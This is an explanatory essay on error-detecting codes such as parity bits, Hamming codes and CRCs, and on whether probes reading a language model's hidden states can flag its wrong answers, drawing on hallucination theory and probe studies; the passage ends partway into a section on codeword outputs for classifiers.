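# Error-detecting codes and whether a neural network's internal states can flag its wrong answers

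## Error-detecting codes and the internal states of neural networks

An error-detecting code adds redundancy to a message so that accidental changes can usually be detected. The sender computes a few extra bits from the message by a fixed rule and sends them with it. The receiver repeats the computation on the message that arrives and compares the result with the extra bits. A mismatch means that something changed in transit. Network cards, disks and memory chips routinely run such checks. The same rule works regardless of the message's content.

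The neural networks behind today's language models can state a false date as fluently as a true one, and their answers have no check bits attached. But a network computes many intermediate values while producing an answer, and researchers have repeatedly found that a simple classifier reading those values can separate right answers from wrong ones well above chance. Training may leave something comparable to a check bit in these values, or the classifier may be detecting something else, such as how hard the question was. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what a code guarantees and under what conditions, and what researchers measure when they look inside a network.

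### Parity and Hamming distance

In 1947, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, left a long calculation running over a weekend. According to the University of St Andrews, he returned on Monday to find that an error near the start had ended it. Hamming (1950) wrote in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* that two Bell computers with 8,900 relays had two or three relay failures a day. The machines checked their own work and stopped when a relay failed, which kept the errors out of the results, but over the weekend nobody was there to restart the computation.

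The simplest check is the parity bit. The sender counts the 1s in the message and appends a bit chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The seven data bits 1011001 contain four 1s, so the check bit is 0 and the transmitted word is 10110010. If noise flips any one of the eight bits, including the check bit, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and rejects the word. If noise flips two bits, the count is even again and the receiver accepts the word.

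How much this matters depends on the noise. Suppose each of the eight bits flips independently with probability 0.01. All eight survive with probability 0.99⁸, or about 0.923, so about 7.7% of words arrive corrupted. Most of these have exactly one flipped bit, which the parity check always detects. There are 28 ways to choose two positions out of eight, so double flips occur with probability 28 × 0.01² × 0.99⁶, or about 0.26%, and larger even numbers of flips add next to nothing. The check therefore misses about 3.4% of corrupted words (0.26 / 7.7). Without the check bit, 6.8% of the seven-bit messages would arrive corrupted, and none of these errors would be detected.

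A single parity bit becomes less reliable as the word gets longer. Hamming worked out the case where noise flips an average of one bit per word, as it does in a 100-bit word when each bit has a 1% chance of flipping. Such a word arrives intact only about 37% of the time, and about 18% of the time it arrives with exactly two flipped bits, which the parity check misses.

A string that satisfies all the rules of a code is a codeword, and any other string of that length is recognisably corrupt. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. MIT OpenCourseWare uses a coin toss to show why this distance matters. If heads is encoded as 0 and tails as 1, the codewords are at distance 1, and flipping one bit turns heads into tails, which is also a valid codeword. Adding an even parity bit changes the codewords to 00 and 11, which are at distance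 2. Flipping one bit then produces 01 or 10, neither of which is a codeword, so the error can be detected.

If any two codewords differ in at least *d* positions, turning one into another takes at least *d* flips, so the receiver detects every error of up to *d* − 1 flips. A parity code has *d* = 2 and detects any single flip. An engineer can also trade some of this detection for correction. Hamming noted that with *d* = 5, a receiver can detect any four errors, or correct one and still detect three, or correct two.

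### Hamming's seven-bit code and its syndrome

Hamming reasoned that a machine that can detect an error should also be able to locate it. His solution uses several parity checks over overlapping sets of positions. In the seven-bit version, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the message and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The first check covers every position whose three-digit binary number has a 1 as its last digit, the second covers those with a 1 as the middle digit, and the third covers those with a 1 as the first digit.

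| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check covers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second check covers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third check covers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Codeword for 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, bit 5 flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, bits 1, 2, 3 flipped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bits of the message 1011 go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The first check covers the message bits 1, 0 and 1, which already contain an even number of 1s, so position 1 gets a 0. The second covers 1, 1 and 1, so position 2 gets a 1. The third covers 0, 1 and 1, so position 4 gets a 0. The codeword is 0110011.

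The three rows of checks, written as 0s and 1s, form the parity-check matrix *H*. The receiver multiplies *H* by the received word *r*, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, to get the syndrome, *s* = *Hr*. The syndrome has three bits, one for each check, and each bit is 0 if its check holds and 1 if it fails. Suppose noise flips bit 5. Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 now contain three 1s, so the first check fails. Positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 contain four, so the second holds. Positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain three, so the third fails. Written from the third check to the first, the syndrome is 101, which is binary for 5. The receiver flips bit 5 back to recover the original word.

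If noise flips bits 1, 2 and 3, the received word is 1000011, every check comes out even, and the syndrome is 000. The received word is itself the codeword for the message 0011, so the receiver cannot tell that the sender meant 1011. An error that turns one codeword into another, so that every check passes, is called undetectable. According to TU Berlin's *Fundamentals of Error-Correcting Codes*, a zero syndrome means either that no error occurred or that the pattern of flips was itself a codeword.

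The received word is *c* + *e*, where *c* is the codeword sent and *e* has 1s in the flipped positions. Because *Hc* is zero for every codeword, *H*(*c* + *e*) = *Hc* + *He* = *He*. The result depends only on the error, so the same check works for any message, and the undetectable errors are known in advance. This code has 16 codewords, so 15 patterns of flips are undetectable, including 7 of the 35 possible patterns of three flips.

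Correction can also produce the wrong message when more than one bit flips. Each of the 16 codewords, together with the seven strings one flip away from it, accounts for 8 strings, and 16 × 8 = 128 covers every seven-bit string. Every string is therefore within one flip of a codeword, so a receiver that always corrects will always produce a valid codeword. If noise flips bits 4 and 5 of the example, the syndrome is 001, the receiver flips bit 1, and the result is 1111111, a valid codeword for the wrong message. Hamming added an eighth bit for overall parity, which raises the minimum distance to 4. Two flips then leave the overall parity even while the syndrome is nonzero, so the receiver can reject the word without attempting a repair.

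### Random damage and cyclic redundancy checks

Each independent check bit halves the fraction of strings that are codewords, so with *r* check bits, a string of random bits passes every check with probability 2⁻ʳ. For the seven-bit code, which has three check bits, this probability is one in eight.

The same code performs far better under the milder noise of the earlier example, where each bit flips with probability 0.01. Used for detection alone, it lets through only about one corrupted word in 10,000, because undetectable errors need at least three flips, which are rare. A code's error rate is therefore defined only for a particular kind of noise.

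The cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is the most widely used check in networks. The sender treats the bits of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a polynomial both sides have agreed on, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes which errors this catches. A 32-bit check accepts about one random string in 4.3 billion (1/2³²), and the choice of code hardly affects that rate. The choice matters a great deal when only a few bits are flipped. The CRC used in Ethernet has a Hamming distance of 4 for messages of up to 91,607 bits, so it catches every error of one, two or three flips in a packet of ordinary size. It also catches any burst of errors confined to 32 neighbouring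 bits.

Two weak checks can catch more errors together than either does alone, but only if they miss different errors. Koopman and colleagues found an example in an aviation protocol that attaches a parity bit to each 16-bit word and a simple sum to the whole message. The parity bits miss two flips in the same word, and the sum misses some pairs of flips in two different words. The smallest error that gets past both flips two bits in one word and two in another, so two checks that each have a distance of 2 give a distance of 4 together.

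### What a code takes for granted

All these guarantees require the sender and receiver to agree on the rule before the message exists, and the sender to apply it to every message. A receiver with the wrong *H* computes a meaningless syndrome. These conditions are easy to overlook because engineers make sure they hold in well-designed communication systems.

A code's guarantee also depends on the noise being of the kind its designer assumed. Koopman and colleagues based their figures on independent random flips and warned that patterned errors may behave differently. Their example was the Controller Area Network, a standard developed for cars and adapted for aircraft, whose CRC has a theoretical distance of 6. The transmitter inserts extra bits to break up long runs of identical bits, and the receiver removes them. If one flip makes a data bit look like an inserted bit and another does the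 reverse, everything between the two shifts by a place. Two flips on the wire can therefore become many in the message, which reduces the practical distance to 2. *32-bit CRCs might be insufficient for WiFi* (2024), a post on a blog about checksums, describes a more recent case. Mohit Balany and Craig Partridge disturbed a wireless network with aluminium foil and produced faults that got past the guaranteed distance of the standard 32-bit CRC.

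For neural networks, the most important condition is that the message was right when the sender encoded it. A check bit computed from a false statement agrees with the false statement. The same problem occurs in computer networks. Internet packets carry a CRC that is recomputed for each link and a simpler checksum that travels with the packet from end to end. Stone and Partridge studied packet traces in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, and their conference abstract reported that about one packet in 30,000 failed the end-to-end checksum, on links whose CRCs should have missed only one error in 4 billion. They traced the errors to sources at all levels of the network, many of which a link's CRC cannot check. For example, if a router damages a packet in its memory and then computes a new CRC for the next link, the new CRC matches the damaged packet.

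The sender and receiver can be the same party. MIT's *Coping with Bit Errors using Error Correction Codes* (2012) describes storage as "communication across time", where a disk writes data and reads it back later. Similarly, one part of a computation can send data to another part, and in this sense one can look for a code inside a neural network.

### Weights, layers, hidden states and logits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the weights stay fixed and people use the network to generate text.

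The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (2026), a paper on using language models in receivers, points out that this kind of training draws the model towards the statistical distribution of its training text. The training procedure therefore rewards a good match with what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

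The same paper proposes repairing garbled messages by using a model's probabilities to rank candidate reconstructions. This works because ordinary language is redundant. Most random letter changes produce a string that nobody would write, such as "the war endxd in 1648", and a reader spots the error at once. But changing "the war ended in 1648" to "the war ended in 1643" produces an equally good English sentence, so a fluency check, which tests spelling and grammar, misses the false date. In coding terms, the change has turned one codeword into another.

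The model computes in layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) writes the hidden state as *h* with one index for the layer and one for the token position, and counts the initial encoding of the tokens as layer 0. A question of 30 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 30 × 33 = 990 hidden states. Researchers usually read either the state at the last token, which draws on all the text before it, or the average of the states over the answer's tokens.

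The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum, so only the differences between logits matter. Suppose the prompt asks for the longest river in France, and the token "Loire" gets a logit of 6.2 and "Seine" gets 5.4. The difference between them, called the logit margin, is 0.8, so the model assigns "Loire" about 2.2 times the probability of "Seine". A narrow margin is the most obvious sign that an answer may be wrong. But the margin comes from the same calculation as the answer, and if the training text consistently favoured the Seine, the model would give the wrong answer with a wide margin.

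### Probes and how to score them

To test whether hidden states carry any further sign of a wrong answer, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that follows facts from a model's training data to its answers, uses a typical method. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer, run the model on the question followed by each answer, and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. At each layer they fit a logistic regression, which multiplies every number in the hidden state by its own coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. They choose the layer that does best on a separate set of questions and use its probe for the final test. Since every question contributes one answer of each kind, the probe cannot succeed just by detecting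 which questions are hard. However, the wrong answers come from the model's own output where possible, while the right ones need not, so the probe might partly be detecting whether the model produced the answer.

A linear probe and a row of the parity-check matrix *H* both define a weighted sum of a list of values that is used to detect errors, but the two rules have different origins. Hamming chose the checks first and built every codeword to satisfy them, so a failed check proves corruption. A researcher training a probe starts with answers already marked right or wrong and looks for a weighted sum that separates them. The network was not built to make its correct answers satisfy that sum, and on a new kind of question they may not.

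The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three wrong answers get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three right ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Many papers score correctness instead of suspicion, which reverses the order but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

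By the same measure, the parity bit in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.98, counting ties as half. It accepts every intact word and rejects 96.6% of the corrupted ones.

For comparison, *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to decide how large a model each query needs, reports 0.83 on medical examination questions for a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has written its answer. A probe that reads the state before the model starts writing scores 0.63. The earlier state reflects only the question, while the later one also reflects the answer. On a set of reasoning tasks the two probes are closer, at 0.92 and 0.81, but a classifier that reads only the question's text already scores 0.74, so much of the apparent signal on those tasks may be the visible difficulty of the question. On the medical questions the same classifier scores 0.53, barely better than chance, which makes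 the 0.83 more interesting than the higher 0.92.

In practice, the gap between an AUROC of 0.8 and parity's 0.98 is wide. Suppose a model is wrong one time in ten, and a detector flags 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 180 of the 900 right ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged answers are actually wrong. A failed parity check, by contrast, always means the word has changed.

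A high score also does not establish where the signal comes from. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) lists simple predictors of failure that require no access to hidden states: longer solutions and solutions the model writes with low confidence are wrong more often. A probe has to add predictive information beyond these before it counts as evidence of an internal check. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests one such confounder, prompt length. Its probe predicts whether a model will solve a programming task before the model writes any tokens, and it lost only a small part of its performance after a correction for prompt length. But length is only one possible confounder, and a signal that exists before the answer cannot check that answer the way a syndrome checks a received word.

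Among these studies, the closest analogue to a check bit comes from arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained one probe to read from the hidden states the answer that the model was about to give, and another to read the correct answer. One of its five detectors compares the two readings and reports an error if they disagree, much as a receiver recomputes a check and compares it with the one received. This method works only where the hidden states carry the correct result alongside the wrong one. If the network never arrived at the correct result, or learned a false one, the two readings can agree on the same wrong number, as the checks did on 1000011. The detectors do little better than guessing in the early layers, but in the later layers they reach 80–90% accuracy on whether the first digit of the output is right.

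A trained network thus comes with no agreed rule and no list of codewords. Its errors are also not independent flips. Some come from faulty hardware, some from a failure to retrieve what the weights contain, and some from falsehoods that the network learned accurately. Any redundancy in its hidden states is a by-product of training. Does any function of those states act as a syndrome for wrong answers?

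## What mathematics says about detecting errors from the inside

To look for a syndrome in a network, one first has to decide what counts as a codeword. The full record of a computation (the question, the answer and the hidden states in between) is a better candidate than the answer's text alone, because "Seine" and "Loire" are equally valid words whichever is correct. The codewords are then the records of computations that give correct answers, the channel is whatever makes the network go wrong, and the syndrome is a function of the record that is zero for correct answers and nonzero for wrong ones.

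The analogy between error-detecting codes and neural networks is weak in three respects. A trained network comes with no list of valid internal states to serve as codewords. A noisy channel corrupts a codeword that was correct when sent, but a network that gives a wrong answer may never have represented the correct one. Finally, every codeword has a syndrome of zero, but a probe's output on correct answers can vary with the topic, wording and length of the question, so the researcher has to choose a threshold.

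Nobody added check bits to the hidden states either, so any redundancy in them must come from limits on which states occur. *Intrinsic Redundancy and Local Robustness in Finite β-Expansion Systems* (2026) studies such redundancy in numbers written in a base that is not a whole number. In the base of the golden ratio, about 1.618, the standard way of writing a number never puts two 1s side by side, so the pattern 11 shows that something has changed. Flipping the second, third or fifth digit of 100100 produces a 11, but flipping any of the other three produces another valid word. Only 21 of the 64 six-digit strings avoid 11, while 32 satisfy an even-parity rule. The number system thus has more redundancy than the parity code, yet it misses single flips that parity always catches. Redundancy helps detect errors only if those errors turn valid strings into forbidden ones, and nobody has designed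 a trained network's hidden states to ensure this.

### Hardware faults, retrieval errors and learned errors

Hardware faults are the errors most like channel noise. For example, a bit flips in a memory chip and the machine computes something other than what the weights specify. The weights and the input still determine the correct value, so running the computation again and comparing the results exposes any fault that does not recur, whether or not the network's answer is true.

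A network makes a retrieval error when it gives a wrong answer although the right one can be recovered from its weights or hidden states. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If V3 can also spell the word, its miscount is a retrieval error, and comparing the count with the spelling would reveal it. An internal check for retrieval errors would provide second-order confidence, which comes from an evaluation partly independent of the process that produced the answer.

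A learned error is a wrong answer that matches what the network learned in training. Large training datasets contain factual errors, and as Kalai and colleagues note, models can reproduce them. If the text consistently named the Seine as the longest river in France, the network's weights, hidden states and answer would all agree, so an internal check would have no record of the correct answer to compare with. Similarly, if a router damages a packet and then computes a new CRC, the CRC matches the damaged packet.

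Guesses also belong here. A network may have learned that people have birthdays but not the birthday of a particular person, so any date it gives reflects its training faithfully. Unlike a copied falsehood, a guess can be detectable, because the hidden states may differ when the network has no stored fact to draw on. That difference would mark the answer as a guess but wouldn't show whether it was correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly found that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge more than whether its answer is true.

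The same wrong answer, such as "the Seine", might come from a flipped bit, a failed retrieval or a textbook error in the training data. A detector's score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test, much as a code's error rate depends on the noise in the channel.

### How far apart the hidden states must be

Whatever the cause of an error, a detector that reads hidden states can work only if those states are distributed differently for right and wrong answers. Let *P* be their distribution when the answer is right and *Q* their distribution when it is wrong. A detector amounts to a set *A* of hidden states that it flags. It raises a false alarm on a fraction *P*(*A*) of right answers and misses a fraction 1 − *Q*(*A*) of wrong ones. The average of the two is the balanced error rate:

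balanced error = ½ [1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*))]

The best detector flags the set *A* that makes *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) as large as possible. That maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions, so the lowest possible balanced error is (1 − TV)/2. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and no detector does better than a coin toss, to 1, when they don't overlap and a perfect detector exists.

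Suppose a probe reduces each hidden state to one number, and that these numbers follow a bell curve with variance 1 for right answers and the same curve shifted up by *d* for wrong answers. The threshold with the lowest balanced error is halfway between the two centres, and its balanced error is Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*. The AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2).

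| Distance between centres | TV | Lowest balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 31% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 7% | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.76 therefore corresponds to a large overlap. The last row has the same AUROC as the eight-bit parity code, 0.98, but a higher balanced error. The parity code's balanced error is only about 1.7% because it never rejects an intact word.

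Balanced error gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so it makes a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the curves are 1 unit apart. At the threshold that minimizes total error, the detector flags only about 4% of the wrong answers. Its total error is 9.9%, compared with 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

The total variation distance (TV) between the hidden states for right and wrong answers can be large even if the network does not check its answers. If a test contained only right answers about geography and wrong answers about chess, the two sets of states might not overlap at all, and a probe could score perfectly by detecting the subject. A probe can also fail when TV is large. If the readings for right answers cluster at −2 and +2 and those for wrong answers at 0, no single threshold separates them well, but a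 detector that flags everything near 0 does.

### A stranger's birthday

The TV limit applies to whatever hidden states a network has. A more basic limit applies to the information those states can contain. The training data and training procedure determine the weights, and the weights and the input determine the hidden states. Random choices along the way add no information about the world. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, therefore implies that no function of the hidden states can contain more information about the world than the weights and the input do.

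If a woman's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, that text would be the same in two worlds that differ only in whether she was born on 3 July or 15 June. A model trained on it would have the same weights in both worlds and, when asked for her birthday, the same hidden states and the same answer. If that answer is 3 July, it is right in one world and wrong in the other. Any detector that reads the hidden states gives the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Training the detector on labelled answers adds outside information, but labels for other people's birthdays do not reveal hers.

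Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. A check for valid calendar dates would reject 30 February but accept all three answers. In coding terms, every valid date is a codeword, so this check cannot detect when one date has been changed into another.

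A network's internal states could still indicate that it is guessing. If it guesses a stranger's birthday at random, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, so a detector that flags every such guess is nearly always right. This detector could earn a high AUROC on a test that mixes strangers with celebrities, but it would score 0.5 on strangers alone because it flags right and wrong guesses alike.

Image reconstruction has the same limit. The software has to rebuild a picture from incomplete measurements, and when two different pictures would have produced the same measurements, there is no way to tell from the data which is real. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) links false details in the output to a quantity called kernel size, which is roughly how far apart two pictures can be while fitting the same data. These pictures resemble two codewords, since no check on the measurements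 can detect that one has been replaced by the other.

*HalluGen* (2025) tested a detector that receives the restored image and the measurement but not the true image. Its AUROC was 0.91 for false details that contradict the measurement and 0.77 for those that agree with it. The second score is still well above chance, presumably because the artificially generated errors have a typical look that a detector can learn. This only helps when false details differ statistically from true ones. It would not help detect a wrong birthday for a stranger, for example, because wrong birthdays follow the same patterns as correct ones.

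### Learning from true statements alone

Most false claims are more closely connected to other facts than a false claim about a stranger's birthday is, so a detector might learn to recognise them by studying enough true statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, analysed this idea as a game. The game starts with a finite or infinite list of possible worlds. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it, which mathematicians call a language. An adversary secretly picks one world as the real one, and a second set of statements to represent everything the language model under test can output.

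The adversary then reveals the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but each must eventually appear. After each one, the detector can check finitely many times whether a given statement belongs to a given world or to the model's output. It then guesses whether the model's output contains anything false. The detector wins if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

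Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can always succeed only if a learner could work out which world is real from the same stream of statements. E. Mark Gold introduced this learning problem in 1967 as "language identification in the limit," and it cannot be solved for many lists of worlds.

A small example shows how a detector that sees only true statements can fail to determine whether a model outputs falsehoods. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world *n* only the first *n* statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The model outputs every statement, so it outputs falsehoods in every world except that last one. The adversary begins by showing statement 1 over and over. Since this could be world 1, the detector must eventually report a falsehood. When it does, the adversary switches to statement 2 and repeats it until the detector reports a falsehood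 again, then moves on to statement 3, and continues in this way. If the detector stops reporting falsehoods while the adversary is repeating statement *n*, the real world is world *n* and the detector has missed the model's falsehoods. If it never stops, the adversary ends up showing every statement, so all of them are true and every report was wrong.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification in 1980. Each language L on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements such that no language on the list contains the whole set and lies strictly inside L. In the example, any finite set of statements also fits inside one of the finite worlds, so the world where everything is true has no tell-tale. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages,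 those that the simplest kind of automaton can recognise. It adds that a learner also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales.

The proof that detection and identification are equally hard shows how to use a solution to either one to solve the other. A learner that has identified the real world can detect errors by checking the model's outputs for one that does not belong to that world. A learner that has a working detector can identify the real world by keeping a list of the worlds that contain every statement seen so far. A world that lacks some true statement drops off the list when that statement appears. A world that contains all the true statements and some false ones would stay on the list forever, but the learner can give that world to the detector as though it were a model's output, and the detector will eventually report the falsehoods. The learner picks the first world that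 passes both tests.

The detector can win for every countable list of worlds if it also sees labelled falsehoods. In this second version of the game, the adversary reveals every possible statement, true and false, each with a correct label. The detector reports a problem once it finds a statement labelled false among the model's outputs. If the model can produce a falsehood, the adversary eventually labels it, so the detector will find it.

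The detector in the theorem, however, succeeds by waiting for the exact falsehood to appear with its label, so it never has to classify a statement it has not seen. A probe trained on right and wrong answers also has labels, but it must generalise from a few thousand examples to new questions, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can. Karbasi and colleagues left open how many labelled falsehoods a reliable detector needs.

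The impossibility result also has a narrow scope. The model in the game receives no prompts, and the detector judges its entire output at once, so a single false statement among billions counts as a failure. The detector has no access to hidden states. "In the limit" means that the detector may take arbitrarily long to settle on the correct guess, and nothing indicates when it has. Other simplifications favour the detector, which has unlimited computing power and error-free examples. But the result covers only detectors that must work in every world on the list, and a detector that can rule out most of those worlds in advance may do much better.

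### Why a code reveals its own checks

Hamming's code shows how much such prior knowledge can help, because a receiver who has never seen its checks can work them out from correct codewords alone. Take four codewords of the seven-bit code from the previous section: 1110000, 1001100, 0101010 and 1101001. A check is a row of seven 0s and 1s, *h*₁ to *h*₇, that selects an even number of 1s from every codeword. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the four codewords give four equations:

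*h*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂
*h*₅ = *h*₁ + *h*₄
*h*₆ = *h*₂ + *h*₄
*h*₇ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₄

The receiver can choose *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₄ freely, and these determine the rest. Setting only *h*₁ to 1 gives 1010101, which is Hamming's first check. Setting only *h*₂ or only *h*₄ to 1 gives the other two checks. *Maximal Recoverability* (2026) defines the "dual code" as the set of rows that give zero with every codeword, and a parity-check matrix as a basis of the dual code. Karimian, Ziapour and Attari (2012), in *Parity Check Matrix Recognition from Noisy Codewords*, used this to recover the checks of an unknown code from intercepted words. If the messages have *k* bits, *k* independent codewords are enough to determine the checks.

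The receiver needs no labelled errors because it knows that the code is linear, so the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Four independent codewords generate all 16, which rules out the other 112 strings. These four also form a tell-tale in Angluin's sense, because no linear code that contains them is a proper subset of Hamming's code.

Facts in general lack the kind of structure that error-detecting codes have. For example, adding two people's birthdays does not give a third person's. In some areas, such as arithmetic, a few rules determine which statements are true, and an internal check could use those rules to look for errors.

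Even for a linear code, noise makes the rules hard to find. In *Characterization of Blind Code Rate Recovery in Linear Block Codes*, Vedantam and Ganti (2026) simulated 1,000 words from a 544-bit code in which about a third of the bits carry the message. At the highest noise levels, flipped bits broke every linear relation between the columns of received bits, and the code appeared to have no redundancy. They could estimate the amount of redundancy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels by discarding the least reliable words and correcting for the remaining errors, whereas a simple count needed 12 decibels. A search for exact rules in hidden states would face a similar problem, because some of the answers that people have marked as correct will be wrong.

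### Producing answers and judging them

In the Karbasi game, the detector is separate from the model it judges. Kalai and colleagues instead used the model itself as the detector and asked how its mistakes in judging answers relate to its mistakes in giving them. Their analysis covers a model after its initial training on text, before further training to make it helpful or honest, and assumes that the text contained no errors.

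The judge faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors and |*V*| the number of valid statements. The theorem is:

error rate in answering ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

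The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can go wrong. An erroneous statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*| in the model's output but a weight of only 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the answering error as to the judging error. The valid statements that the judge rejects make up some share of the training text, and a well-calibrated model devotes about the same share of its output to statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, so the rest of that share must be errors.

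The bound is almost exact for a stranger's birthday. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is right about all the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test. By the theorem, the answering error is at least 99.725%. The actual error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

A model can still judge well on this test and answer badly. Suppose it gives the true date half the time and one particular wrong date the other half. The judge accepts both and rejects the remaining 363. It misjudges only 0.14% of the test, but half of the model's answers are wrong. The rates differ because the test picks wrong dates at random, while the model always gives the same one. CRCs also detect random errors at a different rate from typical ones.

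A second theorem estimates how often a model will face questions like the stranger's birthday. It assumes arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The share of training examples whose question appears exactly once gives an approximate lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts corrections that lower this to about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item is new.

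Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contrasts arbitrary facts with those whose truth one can determine systematically. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the 2025 paper, applies the same contrast to spelling and grammar, which follow patterns a model can learn. Models also rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them often.

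These bounds are compatible with an earlier theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that in a game like Karbasi's, a generator can eventually produce an endless supply of new true statements for any countable list of infinite languages, even where identifying the language is impossible. Their generator may keep to a narrow range of safe statements, whereas a calibrated model has to reproduce the full spread of its training text, including obscure birthdays.

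A model can also avoid these errors by declining to answer. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A database of known answers that returned "I don't know" to every other question would never give a false answer, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. To abstain when it should, a network needs only a sign that it is guessing. Its hidden states could contain that sign even when they contain no information about the correct date.

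An internal check is more promising for references to books and articles. The training text usually mentions a published work many times, so the second theorem's lower bound is low and does not explain why models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such facts less reliably than a database would. If the correct title can still be recovered from the weights, an invented one is a retrieval error. The judge in their theorem uses only the model's output probabilities, so a probe of the hidden states could in principle catch errors that this judge accepts.

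## Experiments that build codes into networks

Engineers have built check bits into networks in two places, since training does not provide designed ones. At the output, they train networks to answer with a codeword instead of a plain label, so that a garbled answer breaks the rules of the code. In the arithmetic, they attach checksums to the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's computation. Both designs have an agreed rule for checking errors, which ordinary hidden states lack, so they are a good test of how much a real code can do inside a network.

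### A codeword for each class

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. It usually has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. The target for each class is a string with a single 1, such as 0001000000 for the digit 3. Any two of these strings differ in only two positions, so the code cannot correct even one error.

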